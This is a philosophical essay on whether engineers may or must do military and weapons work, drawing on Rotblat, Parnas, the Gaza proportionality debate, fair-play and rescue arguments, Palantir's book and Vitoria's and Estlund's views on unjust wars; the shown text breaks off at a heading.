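John Forge (2019), in *The Morality of Weapons Research*, objects to designing weapons even for defence, partly because weapons outlast the war they were designed for. An engineer may know what her government wants a weapon for this year, but other people can go on making and using it long afterwards in ways she can't foresee. Forge concludes that she can't justify giving them the means to do harm. Mikhail Kalashnikov began designing guns while recovering from wounds from fighting the German invasion of the Soviet Union.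 His best-known rifle, the AK-47, came too late for that war, but armies, militias and child soldiers all over the world have used it since.

This is a good reason to count a weapon's uses in later wars, which people designing weapons in an emergency are likely to forget, but not to count only the bad ones. People resisting later invasions have used Kalashnikovs too, and if every scrupulous engineer stopped designing weapons, the next aggressor's victims might lack adequate weapons. Forge could answer that an engineer can't foresee the good uses either. But uncertainty about both doesn't show that the bad uses will outweigh the good, and if it ruled out designing a weapon, it would seem to rule out refusing too.

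Products also differ in how long they last and how easily others can copy them. An interceptor programmed to hit one neighbour's missiles may be obsolete in ten years. A company can cut off a customer's access to a cloud service. Forge's argument is strongest for cheap, durable weapons that are easy to make, and for discoveries that cannot be withdrawn.

### Three conditions and what became of them

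Some scientists have tried to support defence only on certain terms. Three cases show how differently they have set those terms.

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes a 1985 essay in which Rotblat explained that he had convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant anyone to use it, even against the Germans. His reason for working on the bomb therefore depended on there being a German bomb to deter.

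In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, said at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were losing thousands of soldiers a day. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he didn't leave at once. The biographical essay *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up their bomb project long before. He writes in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the 1985 essay, that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

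Rotblat's condition for working on the bomb had failed well before he found out, which is a danger for anyone whose reason for working depends on secret facts about an enemy. Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and they stayed. Rotblat recalls that some wanted to see whether the theory was right, some feared for their careers, and some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. The last might have been a good reason, but it was a new one. It concerned using the bomb in a different war, and the case for deterring Germany did not support it.

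Leaving also didn't undo what Rotblat had contributed. Less than eight months later, the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. His conditions had applied only to his own participation, so they placed no limit on how the bomb was used. He went into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. Even so, he wrote forty years later that he was not an absolute pacifist and couldn't promise to act differently if the same situation arose.

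The Göttingen physicists of 1957 refused to work on one type of weapon. University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”* describes how West Germans had begun to argue over plans to give tactical nuclear weapons to their new army, the Bundeswehr. On 12 April, eighteen physicists, including Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, responded with a public declaration, available in English in University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*. They wrote that each "tactical" weapon would be about as destructive as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. They argued that a small country like Germany would protect itself best by giving up nuclear weapons of every kind, and all eighteen refused to help make, test or use such weapons.

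They didn't reject defence, or even deterrence. They affirmed the freedom that the West was defending against communism and conceded that fear of the hydrogen bomb helped to keep the peace. But they didn't trust it to keep doing so, and thought that failure would be deadly. They also wanted to continue working on peaceful nuclear energy.

Rotblat's reason for working could disappear suddenly, whereas the physicists' refusal was open-ended, and they named no change in the Soviet threat that would end it. That made the refusal easy to keep, because it didn't depend on secret information. They also didn't have to agree on why they were refusing. Lorenz, in a dissertation on the eighteen, describes them as united in action but diverse in motive.

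A critic could say they were happy to be protected by American bombs they would have refused to build. The criticism has some force, since they admitted that the bombs helped. But one can believe that existing bombs deter an attack without believing that another country should acquire them, and the plan they faced was to arm Germany.

David Parnas, a computer scientist, had no general objection to military work. He had written software for fighter aircraft and had been a consultant to the US Naval Research Laboratory for more than ten years when the Strategic Defense Initiative office asked him to join a panel on the computing its missile shield would need. He resigned within a few months, on 28 June 1985, and explained why in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). The software would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing beforehand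 what either would look like. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and there would be no time to fix mistakes during a nuclear attack. Parnas concluded that even if the software worked, no one could ever have good reason to rely on it.

Parnas's condition was that the system had to be trustworthy, and he thought it failed to meet that condition before the work had properly begun. Others on the project disagreed. Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported complaints that he had judged too hastily, since the panel was meant to find problems and try to solve them. Those complaints would be fair if he had only found the problems hard, but he argued that some were inherent in the task, because no amount of research would allow a realistic rehearsal of a nuclear war.

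Two years later his limits had changed. In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said he wanted no more contracts with the US military, which he thought likely to misuse "even perfectly reasonable weapons". He would still consider work that made smaller countries such as Canada more secure. He admired Switzerland for having a force that threatened only invaders, and he approved of precise weapons that could stop an army without hurting anyone else. His objection had shifted since 1985 from a capability to an institution, which he attributed to learning from SDI how the defence establishment worked. Ruth might similarly turn down the targeting job because of one war, and then decide from the way her government fought it that she shouldn't build that government anything else.

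### Agreeing on defence and disagreeing about Gaza

A recent dispute among philosophers centres on the difference between a state's right to defend itself and the justice of a particular war. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, killed more than 1,000 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with a war that had killed more than 68,000 people in Gaza by October 2025. McMahan and two of his critics, Simon Lucas and Daniel Statman, agree that Israel had a right to defend its citizens against Hamas. McMahan nevertheless thinks the war was unjust, because it was neither proportionate nor necessary.

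McMahan argues from assumptions he considers far too favourable to Israel. He supposes that the war killed 24,000 civilians in its first year, all as side effects of attacks on military targets. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that Israeli soldiers' special duties to their fellow citizens let them kill five Gazan civilians to save one Israeli civilian. The war would then have had to save 24,000 ÷ 5 = 4,800 Israeli civilians, compared with 24,000 × 5 = 120,000 people on the trolley ratio. Hamas had killed 27 Israeli civilians in four earlier wars, and about 700 on 7 October, when the border was poorly defended. McMahan thinks there was almost no chance that Hamas could have gone on to kill 4,800.

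He also lists nine things Israel could have done instead, including strengthening the border, stationing more troops there, improving the Iron Dome missile-defence system, and working towards a Palestinian state. He thinks doing even some of these would have protected Israelis better than the war did.

Lucas (2025), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza*, objects that a war may do good besides saving lives, such as deterring other enemies, preventing later atrocities or preserving a state's sovereignty. Lucas thinks that if Hamas had occupied a strip of Israel after everyone there had safely left, Israel would still have been justified in using force to recover it, even if some innocent Gazans died. He believes states owe their own citizens more than McMahan allows, and that McMahan relies too much on guesses about what would have happened without the war.

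McMahan (2025), in *Israel's War Against Gazans*, accepts that other goods count but says that other harms do too, such as the roughly 170,000 people wounded and the destruction of most people's homes and livelihoods. He adds that his critics rely on guesses of the same kind, since anyone who says the war deterred Iran is making a claim about what Iran would have done otherwise. He is right, because no one can judge whether a war was proportionate without comparing it with what would have happened instead, so the uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Lucas is right that counting deaths alone can't settle the matter, but a defender of the war then has to say how much the other goods are worth.

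Lucas and McMahan also disagree about whether citizens share responsibility for what their leaders do. Lucas cites with some sympathy the view that citizens inevitably share in the consequences of their leaders' choices, and he suggests that civilians who applaud atrocities have less reason to complain if they are harmed. McMahan replies that individuals may lose some protection through their own conduct, but not through other people's. Nearly half of Gaza's population are children, who had no say in what Hamas did.

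Statman's objection is more radical. As McMahan (2025) presents it in *A Reply to Statman's Defense of Israel's War in Gaza*, a country facing a serious threat doesn't have to show that its war will be proportionate. On this view, it is unrealistic and unfair to expect a country to give in because defending itself would do too much harm to the enemy's civilians. A country must be free to disregard the harm that results when its enemy cynically uses civilians as shields, or else hiding among civilians would be a way to win.

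McMahan answers that if you could save yourself from a murderer only by also killing 50 children standing around him, you would have to let yourself die, even if he had put them there on purpose. Someone who accepts this needs to explain why a nation would be different from a person. Statman could point to the size of the threat, since Hamas aims to destroy Israel and kill or expel most of its Jews. McMahan replies that a threat depends on what attackers can do as well as on what they want, so a man who means to kill a whole nation with a toothpick is not a threat of mass murder. This seems correct, but it leaves open the factual question of what Hamas and its allies could have done, and Statman is far more pessimistic about that.

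Defenders of the war argue that it was necessary, pointing out that Israel had already built an expensive barrier, which failed on 7 October, and that people from the border towns couldn't safely go home while Hamas kept its weapons. McMahan concedes that some military action in Gaza may have been necessary, but says it doesn't follow that this war was. Israel could have fought in many different ways, and one that gave it slightly less security while killing far fewer civilians might have been the only one that met the necessity requirement. So a person can favour a war against an enemy and still oppose the one her government is fighting.

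Statman also says that the devastation of Gaza will deter Israel's enemies. McMahan thinks it probably will, but he argues that this counts in the war's favour only if the harm to innocent people was a side effect, because harming them as a means of frightening others is terrorism.

People can also come to condemn a war without accepting McMahan's proportionality calculations. In 2023 Walzer called arguments about proportionality "a fool's game", because the numbers are always in dispute and almost any number can be made to look proportionate to some goal. Middle East Eye later reported, in *US political theorist Michael Walzer calls Israel war on Gaza a ‘criminal effort’*, that he had come to object to the war's aims, which he saw as conquering Gaza and expelling the Palestinians. The argument about alternatives to the war also continues. *Peace in Gaza* (McMahan, 2026) replies to the philosopher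 Quassim Cassam, who holds that Israel's only viable strategy is to fight until Hamas is "crushed".

An Israeli engineer could accept either side's conclusion and still work on Iron Dome. The system would be one part of a justified defence if she agreed with Statman, and one of the things Israel should have relied on instead of the war if she agreed with McMahan. If the army asked her to help choose targets in Gaza, whether she should do it would depend on which of them she agreed with.

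## Whether citizens with rare skills owe their country military work

Ruth is permitted to take the missile-defence job, but it doesn't follow that she has to. Suppose she turns down all three firms and works on hotel bookings instead. She is unusually good at tracking software, and her city is safer because other people work on interceptors. One of them, a friend, tells her she is letting the country down. He might mean that she is being unfair to those who protect her, that she is failing to rescue people in danger, or that she owes the state a debt.

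### Paying for protection

H. L. A. Hart gave the fairness argument its classic form in 1955. He held that when people run a joint enterprise by accepting rules that limit their freedom, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls called the resulting duty the duty of fair play. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains that a state produces its benefits because citizens observe restrictions and pay taxes, so anyone who enjoys the benefits without doing the same free-rides on their sacrifices.

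Defence fits this description well. Taxpayers buy the interceptors, conscripts guard the border, technicians watch the radar overnight, and Ruth benefits from their work. The argument also holds when one person's contribution makes little difference. A passenger who dodges the fare doesn't stop the train, but he still takes advantage of everyone who paid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), a free rider acts wrongly on this principle even if the scheme would survive without his help. So Ruth can't answer her friend by saying that the firm will find somebody else.

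Robert Nozick thought the principle implied obligations that people don't have. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and give every adult a day on which to run it, playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick thinks you surely don't have to give up your day when your turn comes. If you did, people could put you under an obligation just by giving you things you never asked for.

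Missile defence is even harder to refuse than the loudspeaker, since an interceptor can't protect Ruth's neighbours without protecting her too. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that receiving a benefit without accepting it isn't enough to create an obligation. Ruth could emigrate, but staying is poor evidence that she accepts the benefit. David Hume made a similar point about people who supposedly consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who wakes up on a ship at sea and can leave only by jumping overboard.

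George Klosko, the leading defender of the fairness argument, replies that some benefits create obligations whether or not people accept the benefits. The benefits must be worth the burdens they place on recipients, the scheme must distribute benefits and burdens fairly, and everybody must need the goods for a satisfactory life. Protection from invasion meets the last condition, unlike neighbourhood entertainment. Simmons objects that this is no longer an argument about fairness. He thinks that if the obligation depends on how badly people need the good, Klosko is relying on an unstated duty to help supply essential goods to those around us.

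This dispute doesn't help Ruth much, because she seems to meet Simmons's own stricter standard. He accepts that people can acquire obligations from benefits they can't avoid, provided they think the benefits are worth the price and know that a cooperative scheme provides them. He doubts that many people meet the second condition, since most think they buy such benefits from the government with their taxes. But Ruth wants the interceptors to work, thinks they are worth paying for, and has a friend who builds them. Her belief in national defence makes the fairness argument harder for her to reject than it would be for a pacifist, who could honestly say that she never wanted this protection.

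### A fair share or a particular job

If Ruth owes her fellow citizens a share of the burden, she still needs to know what that share is. Hart's principle entitles them to restraint similar to their own. They have paid taxes, obeyed the law and perhaps done military service. Most of them haven't let the country choose their careers, and nobody thinks an accountant cheats his neighbours by choosing not to audit the defence ministry.

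Suppose defence takes 3 per cent of national income and everyone contributes in proportion to their earnings. If the hotel firm pays Ruth 100,000 a year, her share is 3,000. If the missile-defence firm would pay her only 80,000, taking that job would cost her 20,000 a year, nearly seven times her share, and she would still pay taxes. If it would pay her 100,000, she would lose no money by taking the job, so it would hardly be a burden unless the work was dangerous or unpleasant.

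This calculation treats money as the only thing the scheme needs, which may be false. Imagine a village filling sandbags as a river rises. Only one woman knows how to run the pump, but she fills sandbags like everyone else while the pump stands idle. She is doing her share, since she works as hard as her neighbours, but she plainly ought to run the pump because people may drown. So a shortage of skill supports the argument from rescue more than the argument from fairness.

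Rules can also make a particular kind of work part of a fair share. Klosko, in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, points out that a theory of what citizens owe must explain what determines the exact content of their obligations, and he connects this with the state's authority to substitute its judgment for theirs in some matters. If Ruth's parliament drafted engineers for a year of air-defence work, and drafted other people for equally demanding service, fairness would give her a strong reason to go, although how far a democratic decision binds someone who thinks it mistaken is a further question. But her country has no such law, and neither her friend's opinion about where she would be most useful nor a minister's can substitute for one. Even if she did owe the work, it wouldn't follow that the government could force her to do it or threaten her employer.

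Before drafting anyone, the government could offer higher salaries. If too few engineers want to build interceptors at current pay, taxpayers may be offering them too little. Telling engineers that the work is their duty would then move a cost that everyone should share onto the people who happen to have the skill.

### When only a few people can help

Anyone who can save a drowning child just by getting their clothes wet ought to do it. This example, made famous by Peter Singer, supports a general duty to prevent grave harm when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice. Because the duty doesn't depend on past benefits, an engineer might owe help to a foreign city under bombardment as well as to her own. Whether she has the duty also depends on whether she is needed, just as a bystander can stay on the bank if a lifeguard has already reached the child.

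Suppose missiles are falling on Ruth's country and a better tracking program would save 30 lives a month. The number of lives she would save by joining the firm depends on how much sooner the program would be ready with her help. If hardly anyone else has her skills, she might bring it forward by three months. If the firm could quickly find someone nearly as good, she might bring it forward by three days, or a tenth of a month. Now suppose instead that the country is at peace, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that missiles will be falling when the program is ready. All the numbers are invented, but they show how urgency and scarcity combine:

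| Expected lives saved if Ruth joins | Few others have her skills | Many others do |
|---|---|---|
| Country under missile attack | 90 | 3 |
| Country at peace | 1.8 | 0.06 |

Saving even 1.8 lives, the peacetime figure, is a serious reason to take the job. But a duty to prevent grave harm doesn't have to be met through military work. In peacetime Ruth might save as many people by writing software for hospitals or giving part of her salary to a good charity. If so, the rescue argument gives her friend no reason to prefer interceptors. During a bombardment she is much less likely to find an alternative that saves 90 lives.

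How much the work would demand of Ruth also matters. A doctor on a plane should help when a passenger collapses, but she doesn't have to spend the rest of her career on planes. Similarly, Ruth might owe her country a few months' work in an emergency without owing it her working life. Her friend could reply that missile defences take years to build, and that lifeguards have to train before anyone is drowning. This is a good reply, and it means the duty can begin before the first missile lands. It still falls on Ruth in particular only if too few other people are doing the preparation.

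A government that chooses to fight abroad usually can't appeal to rescue in the same way. If Ruth's country stopped its present war, both its soldiers and the people it is bombing would be out of danger, so her help is needed because her government keeps fighting. If the army had instead gone abroad to stop a massacre, the victims would need rescuing whoever their rescuers were. The appeal to rescue therefore depends on whether the work would protect people from a grave wrong, and work for a war far from home occasionally would.

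An attack can quickly change what people think they owe their country, as happened in Israel in 2023. Dessauer (2025), in *America's Discontent with Democracy*, recalls that tens of thousands of Israelis had spent nine months demonstrating against their government's plans for the courts. After the attacks of 7 October, 360,000 reservists reported for duty, including many from the technology industry. Gunmen were killing people in Israeli towns that day, and anyone who could stop them had a very strong reason to help. That reason didn't automatically extend to everything the army did in Gaza over the next two years. Once the immediate danger has passed, people who helped at first need to ask again what their work is for.

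Scarcity is also easy to exaggerate. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, which brought machine learning into the Pentagon's systems, after its employees protested. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that many other large technology companies have competed for defence contracts since then, and that Google later returned. Dessauer adds that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have announced work with the American military. He also describes a software company that was willing to help. Special forces in Afghanistan liked its tool for detecting explosives, but senior Pentagon officials kept rejecting it in favour of a worse system from a large contractor. A particular engineer may still be hard to replace, but a general complaint that the industry won't help doesn't show that she is.

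### The technology industry's debt

The company in that story was Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Its chief executive, Alexander Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska, wrote *The Technological Republic* (2025). They stand to gain if engineers accept the book's argument, but the argument still deserves an answer.

Karp and Zamiska argue that the technology industry has "an affirmative obligation to support the state that made its rise possible". *The Technological Republic, in brief* (2026), Palantir's 22-point summary of their book, calls this "a moral debt". They describe how the American government began to fund a wide range of research in the 1940s. Fairchild, whose semiconductor division was one of Silicon Valley's first great companies, built equipment for spy satellites, and for a time all the US Navy's ballistic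 missiles were produced in Santa Clara County. Defence money later paid for forerunners of the internet. Yet people in the valley came to credit their success only to their own inventiveness, they write, and its best engineers now build photo-sharing and food-delivery apps but hesitate to work for the armed forces.

The argument that citizens owe their country something in return for its benefits is old. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison partly because he owes his birth, upbringing and education to the laws of Athens. The argument has force against founders who think they made their fortunes alone. A programmer in California has benefited from public research, courts that enforce contracts, and decades without an invasion. She would be ungrateful to think the country's problems did not concern her.

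It isn't clear who owes a debt for the money the government paid companies in the 1950s. A 28-year-old engineer who studied in Bangalore and moved to California last year received none of it. She benefits from what it built, but so does everyone with a phone. If using the internet creates a debt to the Pentagon, people in other occupations owe it too.

Engineers may also have met some of this obligation already. The Navy received the missiles it paid for. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* describes a tacit bargain in which the country left some clever eccentrics alone in the Santa Clara Valley and received an extraordinary set of new technologies in return. Karp and Zamiska would say that the bargain no longer works because the recent technologies are trivial. That is a fair complaint about food-delivery apps, but not about everything the industry makes, and engineers could just as well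 replace trivial work with medical research as with military work.

The argument is weakest on what form repayment should take. Klosko thinks theories based on gratitude have trouble determining exactly what citizens owe, and this one is a good example. If a neighbour once paid for my schooling, I should be ready to help him, but he can't choose any task he likes and say I owe it to him. A critic in Deseret News (2026) agrees that Silicon Valley owes the country a great deal, including for light regulation and the use of its land, water and electricity, but denies that lucrative defence contracts can repay the debt. The critic is right that selling something to a creditor at a profit doesn't normally reduce what one owes. Karp and Zamiska could answer that the country needs the industry's effort more than its money, as a village might need a doctor who charges for her visits. Their argument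 would then be about need, and it would have to meet the same tests of urgency and scarcity as any other appeal to rescue.

Even sympathetic reviewers think *The Technological Republic* neglects the hardest questions. Robbins, in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, agrees with most of the book's conclusions but says that seven pages are too few for the questions of necessary violence and just war. American Affairs' *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite* finds no plan in the book for turning engineers into patriots. Dessauer, who admires the book, asks when refusing to cooperate with the government might be patriotic. Without an answer, an engineer who accepts that she is indebted to her country still doesn't know whether she owes it help with a particular war.

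### If the other side will use AI anyway

The AI researcher Andrew Ng reached a similar conclusion more reluctantly. In *Does AI Have a Role in Warfare?* (2022), a letter he wrote as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, he sympathises with colleagues who want nothing to do with military uses of AI, and he discloses that an American defence agency funded some of his early research. But he argues that opponents of democracy have AI too. Investigators had found American and European parts in Russian drones, and he suspects that the drones also ran open-source software that his own field had contributed to. He doubts that export controls would keep the technology from people who would use it to do harm. He therefore sees "little choice" but to make sure that democracies have the tools to protect themselves.

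Ng is right that abstaining won't keep AI out of war. If a hostile neighbour is going to send swarms of cheap drones, a country that refuses on principle to build defences against them will suffer. Enough people should therefore build those defences, but this doesn't oblige every capable engineer to take part or justify copying whatever the enemy does. If the neighbour used AI to pick out apartment blocks to bomb, Ruth's country would need better shelters and interceptors, not a similar targeting program.

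Engineers on the other side can use the same argument. A Russian programmer could say that Western countries will build AI weapons whatever he does, so Russia had better have them too. Palantir writes that America's adversaries "will proceed", and no doubt a Chinese company could say the same about America. The argument would justify engineers on every side unless it included a premise about which side would use the weapons justly. Ng supplies one by talking about tools for democracies to protect themselves, but that doesn't cover a democracy that invades its neighbour.

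Ng also doubts that official principles will prevent abuse. A system can technically keep a human in charge of every strike while giving that person so little time and information that they approve whatever it proposes. Ng wants audits, civilian oversight and clear accountability, as with nuclear weapons. Someone who accepts his argument has reason to ask for these before she starts work, even on a system she thinks her country needs.

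### Other ways to pay

Karp and Zamiska write that many engineers enjoy the protection of the American "security umbrella" but bear none of its costs. Taken literally, this is false of any engineer who pays her taxes, since she helps fund that protection just as a teacher or a plumber does, and usually pays more. They may mean that she doesn't share the risks that soldiers run. But an engineer who writes targeting software in a Californian office runs no more risk than one who writes a food-delivery app, so moving to military work wouldn't make her share those risks.

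A company can also do military work without helping to fund defence through federal income tax. Gardner (2026), in *Palantir Pays Zero Federal Income Tax Despite Explosive Growth*, reports that Palantir earned $1.5 billion in the United States in 2025 and paid no federal income tax for the third profitable year in a row, mostly because a new law let it deduct its research costs immediately. Congress allowed the deduction, so this isn't evidence of cheating, but other taxpayers, including engineers who would never work there, covered more of the cost of defence.

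Paying taxes is less than a full share when other people have to serve in person. If the state drafts Ruth's neighbours for two years and exempts her on grounds of conscience, she gets the same protection for a much smaller sacrifice. States have let objectors contribute in other ways. In 1575 William the Silent let Dutch Mennonites, whose faith forbade them to fight, pay money instead. Many Seventh-day Adventists have gone to war as medics and ambulance drivers, and from the 1950s to the 1970s more than 2,200 of them volunteered as subjects in the US Army's experiments with infectious diseases, so it would be unreasonable to call those volunteers free riders.

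Payment is the least satisfactory of these substitutes, because a rich objector hardly notices it. Alternative service is fairer if it is about as long and as hard as military service. For an engineer, it might mean two years on a conscript's pay improving air-raid warnings or keeping hospitals and power stations running under attack. Civilians did such work in the American Civil War. American Affairs describes how a volunteer commission trained thousands of nurses, while a committee of prominent New Yorkers repaired sabotaged railway lines and supported the families of poor conscripts. The committee also raised regiments.

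Purely defensive work is an even more direct answer to the charge of free-riding. If Ruth took the missile-defence job, she would be using her skill to help provide the protection she enjoys, and her friend would have little reason to complain that she had turned down the targeting firm. The charge applies to people who want the protection but leave the whole burden to others, not to someone who pays her taxes, does whatever service the law fairly requires of everyone, and declines one kind of weapons work.

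The sensible rule is that enough people should do each necessary job. If every engineer refused to build interceptors, the city would be defenceless, but if every engineer built them, nobody would maintain the water supply. As an engineer, Ruth can follow this rule and work on hotel bookings, provided she would be willing to help if the interceptor teams became dangerously short of people.

### Where the duty stops

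Even if all these arguments succeed and Ruth owes her country some help with its defence, she doesn't owe it help with an unjust war. Rawls applied the duty of fair play only to schemes that are reasonably just, and Arneson's revised principle, in *Patching up and tearing apart the Hart-Rawls Principle of Fairness*, is about a "just, mutually advantageous, cooperative venture". The restriction isn't arbitrary, because an agreement to cooperate can't take away other people's rights. If five burglars share their takings and take turns breaking into houses, none of them has a duty to burgle when his turn comes.

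A defender of the war could object that a state isn't a gang of burglars, and that no scheme could survive if its members dropped out whenever they disagreed with a decision. This is a good reason for Ruth to keep paying a tax she thinks is too high. But the victims of an unjust war are outside the scheme, so she can't owe it to her fellow citizens to help wrong them.

Debts have the same limit. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a man who has borrowed weapons from a friend shouldn't return them if the friend goes mad and asks for them back, even though they belong to the friend. Similarly, Ruth could owe her country a great deal and still be right to refuse it a targeting system while it was using such systems to take someone else's land.

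The most troubling appeal is on behalf of the soldiers, many of whom are young and had no say in the war. Palantir writes that if a US Marine asks for a better rifle, "we should build it", and that the country can keep debating military action abroad while staying committed to the people it has sent. This is partly right. Ruth might owe these soldiers good field hospitals, or a reliable way out when they are trapped, even though both would help the war a little. But a better rifle protects a soldier mainly by killing the people he is fighting. If they are resisting a wrongful attack, he doesn't gain a claim to Ruth's help in killing them just because his government, which could protect him by bringing him home, has put him in danger.

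But the unjust war doesn't cancel what Ruth owes at home. If the hostile neighbour fired missiles at her city while the army was away, and the interceptor teams couldn't manage without her, she ought to leave the hotel firm and help.

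## Deciding when the facts about a war are disputed or secret

Whether Ruth may build the targeting system depends largely on whether the war is just, and she doesn't know if it is. Her government says the country it is fighting would have become a threat, while critics say ministers want the land. The intelligence that might settle the question is secret.

### Vitoria's rule

The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria addressed this problem in 1539 while asking whether Spain's conquests in America were lawful. In *The Second Relectio*, he holds that a subject who is convinced a war is unjust must not fight in it, even if his ruler orders him to. He thinks a subject who merely has doubts may follow his ruler to war, and ought to.

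Under the rule about conviction, a subject who is convinced that a war is unjust must refuse to fight, because the enemy in an unjust war is innocent and no ruler can authorise anyone to kill innocent people. Vitoria adds that the subject must refuse even if his conviction is mistaken, because nobody should act against their conscience.

Vitoria's reasons for letting doubters fight are more practical. A ruler can't explain every decision to everyone, and a state would be in grave danger if its soldiers refused to fight until they were satisfied that the war was just. Vitoria also argues that people in doubt should take the safer course, and that a subject who stays at home risks betraying his country to its enemies, which is much worse than fighting despite a doubt. Adrian, another theologian, had argued that a doubter who fights risks mortal sin. Vitoria replies that Adrian has confused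 doubting whether a war is just with doubting whether one ought to serve in it. For example, a court officer may suspect that a sentence is wrong and still be sure that he has to carry it out.

The comparison with a court is the weak point, because a judge normally gains nothing by convicting, while a ruler who fights for a province may get it. Vitoria writes that princes are judges in their own cases and nearly always believe their cause is just. He therefore requires a prince to hear the people who oppose the war and to rely on the judgment of many wise and upright men. Members of the prince's council must examine the cause themselves, and they share the guilt if they neglect to. These safeguards are sensible, but a subject can't assume that his own ruler has observed them.

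Vitoria excuses ordinary subjects from examining the cause of a war partly because they couldn't stop it anyway. This fits Ruth less well, since she can vote, argue in public and turn down a job. Vitoria also says ignorance is no defence when a war is plainly unjust, since otherwise we would have to excuse the soldiers who crucified Christ. He also holds that a ruler may not seize land from its lawful possessor while the title is in doubt. So if Ruth learned that her government was fighting to seize such land, she would know that the war was unjust by Vitoria's rule.

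Catholic teaching has since given more weight to the individual's conscience. DeCosse, in *Archbishop Broglio's Comments on Conscience Exemplify Catholic Morality*, traces the change to the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s. In 2007 Pope Benedict XVI beatified Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer whom the Nazis had executed for refusing to fight. In January 2026 Timothy Broglio, the archbishop for the American armed forces, said it would be morally acceptable for soldiers to disobey an order to attack Greenland. But Jägerstätter was convinced that Germany's war was unjust, and even Vitoria would have told him to refuse, so his example doesn't show what people should do when they can't tell whether their war is just.

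### Whether a fair decision can bind people who think it wrong

In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), Estlund defends deference without assuming that governments are usually right. He imagines a jailer holding a man whom a fair court sentenced to 20 years for embezzling $1,000. The jailer can see that anything over five years is indefensible, and after five years he could easily let the man escape. Estlund thinks the jailer shouldn't, because deciding the sentence was the court's job. The prisoner suffers a wrong, but the jailer doesn't commit it.

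Estlund thinks the same can be true of a soldier in an unjust war. He finds Vitoria too optimistic about how well rulers and their advisers judge wars. No real political process is reliable enough to remove every citizen's doubts, so if citizens have a general duty to obey, it has to hold even when the government makes mistakes.

The duty depends on demanding conditions. The decision must come from a process that honestly and competently tries to find out whether the war is just, which Estlund calls the honest mistake standard. Suppose citizens sent people to prison by voting for whomever they wanted to be rid of. Everybody, including the accused, would have one vote, so the procedure would be fair in a way. But nobody would be trying to find out who was guilty, and a jailer couldn't defend himself by pointing to the result. Estlund lists signs that a country's decisions about war may be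 similarly defective, including restricted debate, official deception, and a political system dominated by people eager to fight.

An order also doesn't bind if the official view of the facts is "not even close" to a reasonable conclusion. Estlund applies this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, supposing for the sake of argument that the American political system met his standard. A soldier who rightly believed that Iraq was no threat would still have had to fight, provided the government's contrary belief wasn't too unreasonable. If the government was being disingenuous, the soldier might have been free or obliged to refuse. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) objects that Estlund doesn't adequately separate the gravely wrong orders that bind from those that don't. Estlund admits that "not even close" is vague.

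Renzo (2025) points out in *Fighting Unjust Wars* that a convict lives under the court that sentenced him, so he may have a duty to accept its honest mistakes, but the people whom an army attacks abroad have no such duty. Renzo thinks a legitimate state's order creates only a presumption in favour of obeying. A soldier may set it aside if he has good grounds to believe the state is mistaken and is confident enough of this. How carefully he must check depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. This view is more plausible than Estlund's original one because it lets the victims' rights affect what the soldier must do.

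Ryan (2011), in *Democratic Duty and the Moral Dilemmas of Soldiers*, argues that McMahan gives too little weight to institutions. What he calls the argument to democratic duty is that democracies generally fight for good reasons and their citizens depend on the armed forces for protection. If soldiers refused whenever they disagreed, those forces might not be there when the country needed them, so soldiers should fight even in the occasional unjust war. Ryan compares this to deciding whether to fight in a particular battle. The Battle of New Orleans took place about two weeks after Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty, but hardly anyone thinks each soldier should decide for himself which battles of a just war are worth fighting.

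This argument faces McMahan's objections that governments lack a court's safeguards when they decide on war, and that foreigners suffer for their mistakes. Ryan answers that the US Constitution gives the decision to the legislature to slow it down and favour defensive wars, but he concedes that politicians now largely ignore this. He agrees that it is unfair to make foreigners suffer, but thinks it is also unfair to expect soldiers to refuse to fight when they may go to prison for refusing. Ryan, a pacifist, concludes that war places soldiers under duties that contradict each other.

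Neither argument shows that Ruth must help. Nobody has ordered her to, and even Estlund lets a jailer resign if he gives due notice. The arguments also may not fully protect her if she does help. In *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) suggests that an official command may permit a soldier to do what a vigilante may not. Ruth would be working with the state's approval but not under its orders, so unlike a soldier, she couldn't say that someone else made the decision to take part.

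### Which mistake is worse

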